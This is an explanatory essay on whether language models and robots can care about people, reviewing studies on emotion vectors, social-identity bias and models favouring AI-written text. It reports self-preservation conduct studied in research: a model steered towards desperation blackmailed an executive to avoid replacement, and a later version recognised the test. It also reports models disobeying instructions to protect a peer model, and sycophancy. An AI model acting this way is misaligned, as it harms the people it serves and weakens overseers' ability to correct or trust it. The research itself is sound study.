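Engineers could probably choose what triggers a machine's sympathy, but it would be harder to make the trigger match the people they want it to care about. A robot that responds to faces may react to a doll in a care-home lounge but not to a resident lying face down on the bathroom floor. Responding to movement and voices as well would help, but an unconscious resident may neither move nor speak.

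Even if a robot's detector rarely mistakes objects for people, much of the robot's sympathy could go to objects when most of what it sees isn't human. Suppose a hospital robot passes 1,000 things in a day, of which 20 are people, and it mistakes 1% of the rest for people. It would then care about 20 people and about ten coats, posters and mannequins. If it divided its time equally among them, about a third would go to objects. Engineers could make the detector stricter, but it might then miss a patient whose face is bandaged.

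People could also exploit the trigger. Byrnes points out that anyone who cares about your feelings gives you a reason to fake them. A thief could play a recording of someone crying to draw a robot away from a door, and a chatbot that wrote convincingly about its suffering might persuade the robot to help it. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, tried to help the company's language model LaMDA, which Byrnes considers a real case of misplaced sympathy.

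Whether such sympathy is misplaced depends on what can suffer, and people disagree about that. Byrnes takes no position on insects. A robot designed to sympathize only with humans would not waste sympathy on teddy bears, but it might also leave a dog in a burning house.

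## What a language model learns from text about human bodies and feelings

Engineers may not need to build a sympathy circuit if a machine can learn to care from what people write. People have written an enormous amount of text describing their pain and arguing about who deserves help. A language model learns to predict that text, so it presumably has to learn human concepts of pain and norms of care. On this argument, a robot run by a language model could care about people without having a body like theirs, because learning from language would produce the concern that bodily similarity produces between humans.

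To care about people, a language model would have to get from text a knowledge of what hurts them, a disposition to give that knowledge weight, and perhaps a sense of belonging with them. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The warehouse system that scheduled shifts around workers' back pain had the knowledge but not the disposition. A good vet knows what hurts horses and gives that knowledge weight, without thinking of horses as her own kind.

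### Four models rate 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on general scales, such as how good or bad and how exciting something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. One of the senses was interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body, which is the closest of the six to pain.

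The researchers gave the same tasks to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. When the researchers asked about senses and movements, they got the reply that a model has no biological body and can't experience what the word refers to, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it. The ratings therefore test what the models know about people, which is part of what cognitive empathy requires.

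GPT-4's average ratings of how good or bad things are correlated with people's at 0.93. The correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for actions with the hand or arm (0.66). Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agree with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
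|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts of the body (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On interoception, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, with a gap of 0.11 standard deviations. The gaps for the other three models ranged from 1.84 to 4.06. Text can therefore contain a lot of information about inner feelings, but those three models didn't extract it well.

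The OpenAI models matched people even less well on movement than on the senses, while the Google models did about equally poorly on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movements, or that understanding movement depends more on having a body. For example, few people would write down that they tense their stomach when someone lifts them out of a chair, though knowing this would help a robot that lifts people.

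GPT-4 and Gemini had also learnt from images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales that people's ratings link more strongly to vision. The strength of this link explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. Images probably helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies keep much of the training secret. Images clearly weren't enough for interoception, where Gemini had the largest gap of all.

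These models date from 2023, but newer models still have the problem. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract concepts and found a large, consistent gap between their answers and people's when the models had to come up with a concept's properties themselves. In other research that the paper cites, models came closer to people when they only had to rate words for emotion and the senses. *The Grounding Gap* also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found features related to the senses, inner states and social life.

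Models may therefore have learned more about human experience than they mention unprompted. Part of the gap could be stylistic, if models trained to be helpful tend to answer like a dictionary. But the gap could matter for a robot that bathes people in a care home. The robot might correctly say, when asked, that water at 55 °C would hurt a resident, yet not consider whether the water is too hot when told to bathe six residents by nine o'clock.

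Neither study tested whether a model can predict what will hurt a particular person. A model could be wrong about how much people use their torsos when lifting and still give all of a nursing textbook's instructions for lifting a patient.

### More desperation, more blackmail

A machine can know that hot water hurts without turning on the cold tap. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for something inside the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that might influence what it does with such knowledge.

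They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity on those stories. This activity is a long list of numbers, so they could average it and calculate

emotion vector = average activity for one emotion − average activity across all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. They could then steer the model towards or away from an emotion by adding some of that emotion's vector to the model's activity or subtracting it.

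The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The user expressed no fear in either case, so the vector must have reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

Steering also changed the model's choices. In one scenario, the model played Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair.

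| Steering | Runs in which the model blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

Blackmail requires knowing what would hurt someone. The model could work out that exposure would ruin Kyle's marriage, and in some runs it used this to blackmail him. Steering gave the model no new facts about Kyle, but it greatly changed how the model used the facts it had. So knowing what hurts people is not enough to make a model protect them.

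Calm may have reduced blackmail by making replacement seem less urgent, which would give Alex less reason to threaten anyone, so the result doesn't show that calm made the model care about Kyle. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

The "loving" vector sounds closer to sympathy. It became more active just before the model replied to users, whether they were frightened, angry or bored. But steering towards it made the model more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people when it shouldn't. One user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely gave reasons for doubt, but when steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift. Steering away from "loving" made the model blunter.

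So the vector seems to produce warmth, which is different from concern for someone's good. A carer can show warmth without that concern, for example by cheerfully agreeing that a resident can stop taking her heart tablets. The experiments didn't test whether any vector makes a model give something up to help a person, so they don't show that the model has sympathy.

### The character that developers train

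Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to write an assistant's replies. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in a novel. Developers can't specify what the character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learnt about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for the public, claims that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits.

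This is a company's account of its own product, but the measurements partly support it. The same vectors were active for the emotions of users and fictional characters as for those of the assistant, so the model had apparently learnt them from text about people in general. Its preferences among activities were also mostly similar before and after the assistant training. The main change was a weaker preference for harmful and unsafe tasks, which suggests that text alone had not fully taught it to avoid harming people.

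A human-like character may also have human failings. When the researchers steered Alex towards desperation, it wrote that threatening Kyle was its "only chance to survive". Man and Damasio want robots to have fragile bodies so that the robots have something to lose. Alex had no body, but the model was trained on a great deal of text by people who did, and it could write as though its survival were at stake, which in this case made it more dangerous to a human.

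None of this shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out. They didn't find an emotional state that persisted in the model's activity throughout a conversation. The vectors seem to represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words.

Researchers elsewhere have tested similar steering on models whose internal workings are public:

- *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the expected effect in all nine models it tested, but its comparison across models measures changes in internal activity, not in how the models treat people.
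- In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which all agreed that steering between joy and anger had changed its tone. Steering towards anger also turned the text into garbled swearing, so the method can damage a model as well as change its mood.
- *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) took emotion vectors from images and used them to change which emotion three models predicted.

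These tests make it more likely that emotion vectors are common in language models, including ones that can process images. They don't confirm the blackmail result, because a change in tone or in a predicted emotion doesn't necessarily change how a model treats anyone.

### Sentences that begin with "We are"

A robot might also care about people because it counts them as part of its own group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether models pick up the human habit of favouring "us" over "them". They collected 2,000 sentences from each of 77 models, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". They then used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They did the same with sentences people wrote on the web.

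The table gives the difference in odds. If 20% of the "They are" sentences were positive, their odds of being positive would be 0.25. Odds 93% higher are about 0.48, so about 33% of the "We are" sentences would be positive.

| Who wrote the sentences | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| People on the web | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models that completed the bare phrase | 93% | 115% |
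| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan posts | 361% | 550% |
| Models in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in real conversations | 86% | 158% |

The models were about as biased as the text they learnt from, but later training could change this a great deal. Further training on posts by US Republicans and Democrats made the bias much stronger. When Hu and colleagues removed positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them" from those posts, a small GPT-2 model trained on the rest ended up about as biased as it was before the extra training, or less. Models trained on human preferences also tended to be less biased.

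*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) extended the test to Chinese models and 240 social groups. It found the same bias, which persisted in real conversations and may have been stronger there.

The experiment doesn't show that models see themselves as human. "We" could be a family, a software company or a football team, and a model that continues a sentence from the web writes what the sentence's author might have written. A chatbot may answer differently when describing itself. Xu and colleagues, for example, had to reword their questions because one reply stated that the model had no human body. To find out whether a model sides with humans, researchers would need tests that pit AI against humans.

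A model also gives up nothing by favouring a pronoun, and nobody in the experiment needed help. Even if "we" did mean humanity, kinder sentences about people wouldn't show that a model would give up anything for them.

### Cats, dogs and pigs

Text about animals gives clearer evidence of whose interests a language model has learnt to favour. Speciesism means giving a creature's interests less weight because of its species. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argued early on that training text contains patterns of denying that animals have minds, and that language models reproduce these patterns.

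In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), most models expressed slightly less speciesism than the average person on a questionnaire about attitudes to animals. But when they had to choose whom to save, they favoured one human over many animals more strongly than people did. So the questionnaire would have been a poor guide to the models' choices, just as a high score on the "Ascent of Man" slider could accompany a lack of concern for people.

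Models almost always refused to go along with harmful statements about cats, dogs or dolphins, but often accepted or expanded on similar statements about pigs, cows and chickens. They seem to have learnt which animals people keep as companions and which they eat. Bodily likeness doesn't explain the difference, because a dog is no more like a language model than a pig is, and not obviously more like a human either.

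Training a model to be considerate towards humans didn't remove its bias against animals. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT models, which the company had trained to avoid content harmful to people, produced text harmful to animals even when nobody tried to trick them into it. Instructions against speciesism helped only partly.

A language model's preference for humans over animals is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that robots would neglect humans, because it shows that a machine with no human body can put humans first in its answers. But the model learnt that ranking from people, who also rank each other. A model that learns to rank dogs above pigs could also learn to rank a respected doctor above a homeless man.

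### What a robot would inherit

A robot run by a language model would start with a lot of human knowledge. The care-home robot would know that hot water scalds and that old people bruise easily, despite never having had skin. It would also start with whatever concern its training had produced and some human favouritism. But it couldn't learn from text how hard its own gripper was squeezing. It would have to learn which force-sensor readings go with "gently" and which with "too tight".

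Xu and colleagues hope that sensors and robotics will bring models closer to human understanding, and mention systems that already combine vision, language and action. This might work for senses that robots and people share. The improvement with images suggests that what a model learns through one sense can also help with related ones. But a robot would learn from its own body, and water at 55 °C may be harmless to a steel gripper. A robot that learnt "too hot" only from damage to itself could therefore have a worse idea of a safe bath temperature than it got from text.

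As with the robot that judged people's pain by its own fans, the remedy would be to train this one on data about people too, for example by pairing its grip readings with records of whether residents bruised.

Later training could also change how much the robot's knowledge affects what it does. If engineers reward it only for finishing baths quickly, it may still know about scalds but become less likely to wait for the water to cool. If they also penalise scalds heavily, it may become more careful than it was after learning from text alone.

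The robot's sense of "we" might also shift if it learned from thousands of hours of reports by other robots, in which "we" are the machines that finish on time and "they" are the residents who block the corridor. Training on the partisan posts made models much more hostile to an unnamed "them", and training on these reports might do the same. Hu and colleagues' experiment with edited posts suggests that engineers could limit this hostility by choosing the reports carefully.

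None of these experiments put a language model in a robot and trained it on the robot's own experience. To test the effect of such training, researchers could put copies of one model into two robots, one with heat-sensitive skin and one with bare steel hands. Before and after each robot practised with its own body, they could have it choose between giving a resident a quick bath that was slightly too hot and a slower one at a safe temperature. If both robots continued to choose the safe bath, their concern for the resident would not depend on having skin like hers. If only the steel-handed robot stopped choosing it, bodily experience would have weakened what the model had learnt from text.

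## Whether language models favour other AI systems over people

Language models have no bodies to compare, so a model that favours its own kind might instead prefer text that reads like its own, or side with anyone it believes to be an AI. Hu and colleagues found that models pick up a bias towards "us" from human text. They didn't make the models choose between AI and humans, but several other experiments have.

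### The same product, described twice

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models had to recommend a product or film to buy, or a paper to include in a literature review, without being told who had written each description.

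For the products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new advertisement from the list. For the papers, a model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. For the films, the model got only the title and year.

The models might have chosen the AI descriptions because those descriptions were better. To check this, the researchers had 13 people make the same kinds of choices without knowing who had written what. They counted a preference as bias only if models chose the AI text more often than people did.

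| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for films that GPT-3.5 described.

Many models also tend to pick whichever item comes first. GPT-4 did so for 73% of its film choices. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency couldn't favour the AI text, but it could make a preference for that text look weaker. Suppose a model picks the first item in 80% of trials regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest. It would choose the AI text only 58% of the time. Some models may therefore have a stronger preference than the table shows.

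Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the paper, gave results for each model. These are for text by GPT-4:

| Model that chose | Chose the AI text for products | Chose the AI text for papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83% | 79% |
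| Qwen1.5-14B | 84% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |

Models from other companies mostly chose GPT-4's text about as often as GPT-4 did, so they weren't just favouring their own writing. The smallest model showed almost no preference. For products, GPT-4 chose the AI text at nearly the same rate whether the instructions for writing it asked for an attractive advertisement (88%) or only a product listing (87%), so salesmanship doesn't explain that result either.

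The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. The 13 participants were research assistants, not shoppers, and only six judged each kind of item. In the 2024 version, they could also say they had no preference. The researchers counted this as not choosing the AI text, but excluded unclear answers from models. Excluding the "no preference" answers too would raise the rate at which people chose GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, which is still below GPT-4's own 77%.

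Laurito and colleagues also point out that the bias may be against writing that suggests a person of a particular class or nationality, which AI text rarely does, rather than against humans in general. If so, a human who wrote like a model would be rated as highly as a model.

### Nine models read résumés

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether language models favour their own writing when they screen job applicants. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. It then compared its summary with the person's, in random order, and chose the stronger one. Both summaries described the same applicant, so differences in qualifications couldn't explain the choice.

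The researchers measured self-preference as

share of choices for the model's own summary − share for the person's summary

A gap of 82 percentage points means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

Some of this could reflect better writing, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, pronoun use and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. They then had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. All three models tested this way consistently chose their own summary, even where people thought the human one was better.

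Neither control is complete, because the adjustment covers only features the researchers measured, and only three people judged each type of comparison. The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. The conference abstract by Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) gives a range of 68% to 92%. But a gap this large is unlikely to come from quality alone.

A preference for AI-written text could matter to job applicants. In simulated hiring rounds, models filled four interview places from five human-written summaries and five AI versions of them. The models favoured the AI versions in all 24 occupations, by 23 to 60 points, and the gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

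"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for this, though, because models' preference for AI writing over human writing was much stronger and more consistent than any preference for their own writing over another model's. When GPT-4o compared its summaries with those of another company's model, DeepSeek-V3, it preferred DeepSeek's by 39 points. DeepSeek preferred its own by 28 points, but this fell to 12 after the statistical adjustment.

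Xu and colleagues then told the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumés and to focus only on quality. The gap fell from 79 points to 30 for one of Meta's Llama models, from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. The models' guesses about authorship may have been influencing their choices. But the instruction also told them to focus on quality, so the gap may have fallen just because they assessed the résumés more carefully.

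### When the label says "human"

If models liked AI text because an AI wrote it, labelling it as AI-written should make them like it more. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a test of this in which people and 13 models judged literary passages with no label, the correct label or the wrong one. People chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 61.5% when the label said a human had written it. The models were also biased towards the human label, even when the AI label credited "an award-winning AI".

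Passages were judged less favourably when they were attributed to an AI. This is hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to AI, but it might not apply outside literature, because people and models may both expect humans to write literature better.

Models do seem to rate AI highly as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when only the job's title was changed to an AI-related one. But expecting AI jobs to pay well doesn't require caring what happens to an AI.

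### Sixty-four agents and a table of points

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's minimal group experiment for 64 agents run by GPT-4o-mini. In the first condition, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, column 7 gave each 12, and column 13 gave 7 to the first and 18 to the second. When the recipients came from different groups, the in-group member was always first, so a low column number meant favouring the in-group. As a baseline, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group, and their average choices were all close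 to column 7.

The three tables differed in how much the outsider lost when the in-group member gained.

| Typical trade-off | Average column, other group also agents | Average column, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| In-group gains 2, outsider loses 4 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| In-group gains 1, outsider loses 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| In-group gains 4, outsider loses 2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When the other group also consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three tables. In the second table, for example, the average choice was close to 15 points for the in-group member and 9 for the outsider. The bias also grew over repeated trials. When the researchers described the other group as human, the bias disappeared. Swapping the rows of the second table reversed the agents' choices, as expected if they were responding to group membership rather than favouring low column numbers.

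Wang and colleagues think this happens because the agents learnt to favour "us" from human text, but also learnt a norm of restraint towards humans, which suppresses the habit when they believe they are dealing with people. In further tests, agents led to doubt that the others were human favoured their own group again, which supports this explanation.

If this is right, a robot would treat people fairly only when it recognised them as people. Suppose a care-home resident asks for help through an app, and the robot mistakes her message for an automatic alert. It might then answer another robot's request before hers, even if it would have gone to her first had she asked in person.

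But the agents may not have seen themselves as AI. In the instructions they published, Wang and colleagues gave each agent the role of a boarding-school pupil with a name, interests and personality traits. One agent said it had made an extreme choice because it wanted to support its "classmate". It may have been acting out how a schoolchild treats a rival group. If so, telling the agents that the other group was human might have interrupted the role-play, or led them to suspect that the experiment was about fairness. A third condition, with teachers or dolphins as the other group, would show whether the word "human" has a special effect.

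### Following the majority

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) avoided this problem by truthfully telling 12 models that they were AI assistants. Each model answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers recorded how often it switched from its own answer to the wrong one.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that followed |
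|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed other AI systems somewhat more than they followed unlabelled participants. They strongly discounted an arbitrary out-group but didn't significantly discount humans. This fits a norm of treating humans differently from other outsiders, which the researchers suggest could come from training that rewards deferring to people. More simply, they suggest, the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the "human" label added no information.

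Believing someone's answer is also different from caring about them. A patient may trust a doctor she dislikes, and a model may reasonably expect other AI systems to be good at test questions. Most of the group effects disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering.

### Four explanations and a way to separate them

A preference for familiar style best explains the choices between descriptions and résumés. The models saw only the text, they also favoured text written by other companies' AI systems, and in the literary test they liked a passage less when it was labelled as AI-written. Style can't explain the results of the points experiment, because the recipients hadn't written anything.

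Imitation of human group behaviour could explain the points. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) supports a version of this. In most of the models tested, agents that had watched their group favour its own members did the same. When a scripted history showed their group favouring the other side, they favoured the other side too. These agents followed what they had seen their group do, unlike the simulated agents that evolved prejudice by copying whatever brought rewards.

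Role-play could also explain the points, at least for agents with a schoolchild's name and hobbies. The two explanations overlap, since a model playing a child draws on what it has learnt about how children behave.

The last explanation is that models have a regard for other AI systems because they are AI. The closest finding is in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which reports that the models tested sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model. This would count as regard for AI only if the models did more to protect another model than they would for a person in a similar position. They might instead have learnt from stories that colleagues protect each other, and apply this to any colleague, human or AI.

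An experiment could separate the four by varying one thing at a time. Suppose a model runs a repair service and receives two equally urgent requests, one from a person and one from another AI system. The experimenters could rewrite the requests in a human or an AI style, swap the sender labels, and cast the model as a human or an AI. They could also give the model its own task, so that helping either sender would take time it needed.

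| Explanation | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Familiar style | Help whoever's request is in AI prose, whatever the label |
| Imitation of group behaviour | Favour whichever side it has seen its group favour |
| Role-play | Favour humans when cast as a human and AI when cast as an AI |
| Regard for AI as such | Favour the AI in every style and role, even at a cost to its own task |

The experimenters should also include requests from AI systems made by other companies, to test whether a model favours AI systems in general or only copies of itself.

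### What newer models do

Most of this evidence comes from older models. Laurito and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models from around the same time, and the newest models in the hiring study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including some from 2026, in a version of the minimal group experiment where the models split ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider.

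When the agents couldn't keep any points, 12 of the OpenAI models clearly favoured their own group. The typical difference was about 6 points, as in a split of 8 to 2. When agents could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. Wang's agents couldn't keep points either, and they might have shown less favouritism if they could. GPT-4o-mini, the model Wang used, favoured its group in Chen's experiment by 2.7 points when it couldn't keep any and by 1.5 when it could.

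Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly in both versions. Training may have made them fairer, or they may recognise a famous psychology experiment and give the answer that looks good. But Astra responded strongly to a scripted history in which the groups had taken sides, so it can still pick up favouritism from its input.

None of Chen's groups consisted of humans, and the experiment didn't involve judging writing. A model that splits points evenly might still prefer a résumé written by an AI to one written by a person.

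### From prose to a person on the floor

These choices are weak evidence about how a robot would care for people. Nobody in the experiments was hurt, and the models were choosing products, papers, films or applicants, so they could prefer AI text without any concern for its author. By contrast, a robot that finds a resident on the floor has to notice that she is in trouble and treat that as important enough to stop what it is doing.

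A preference for AI prose could still affect care when people send written requests for help. Suppose one resident messages a robot "leg bad again cant get up", while another resident's son has a chatbot write the same robot three polite paragraphs about a draughty window. If the robot ranks requests as the models ranked résumés, it may deal with the window first and leave the resident who can't get up waiting. The robot wouldn't be favouring machines over people, since both residents are human.
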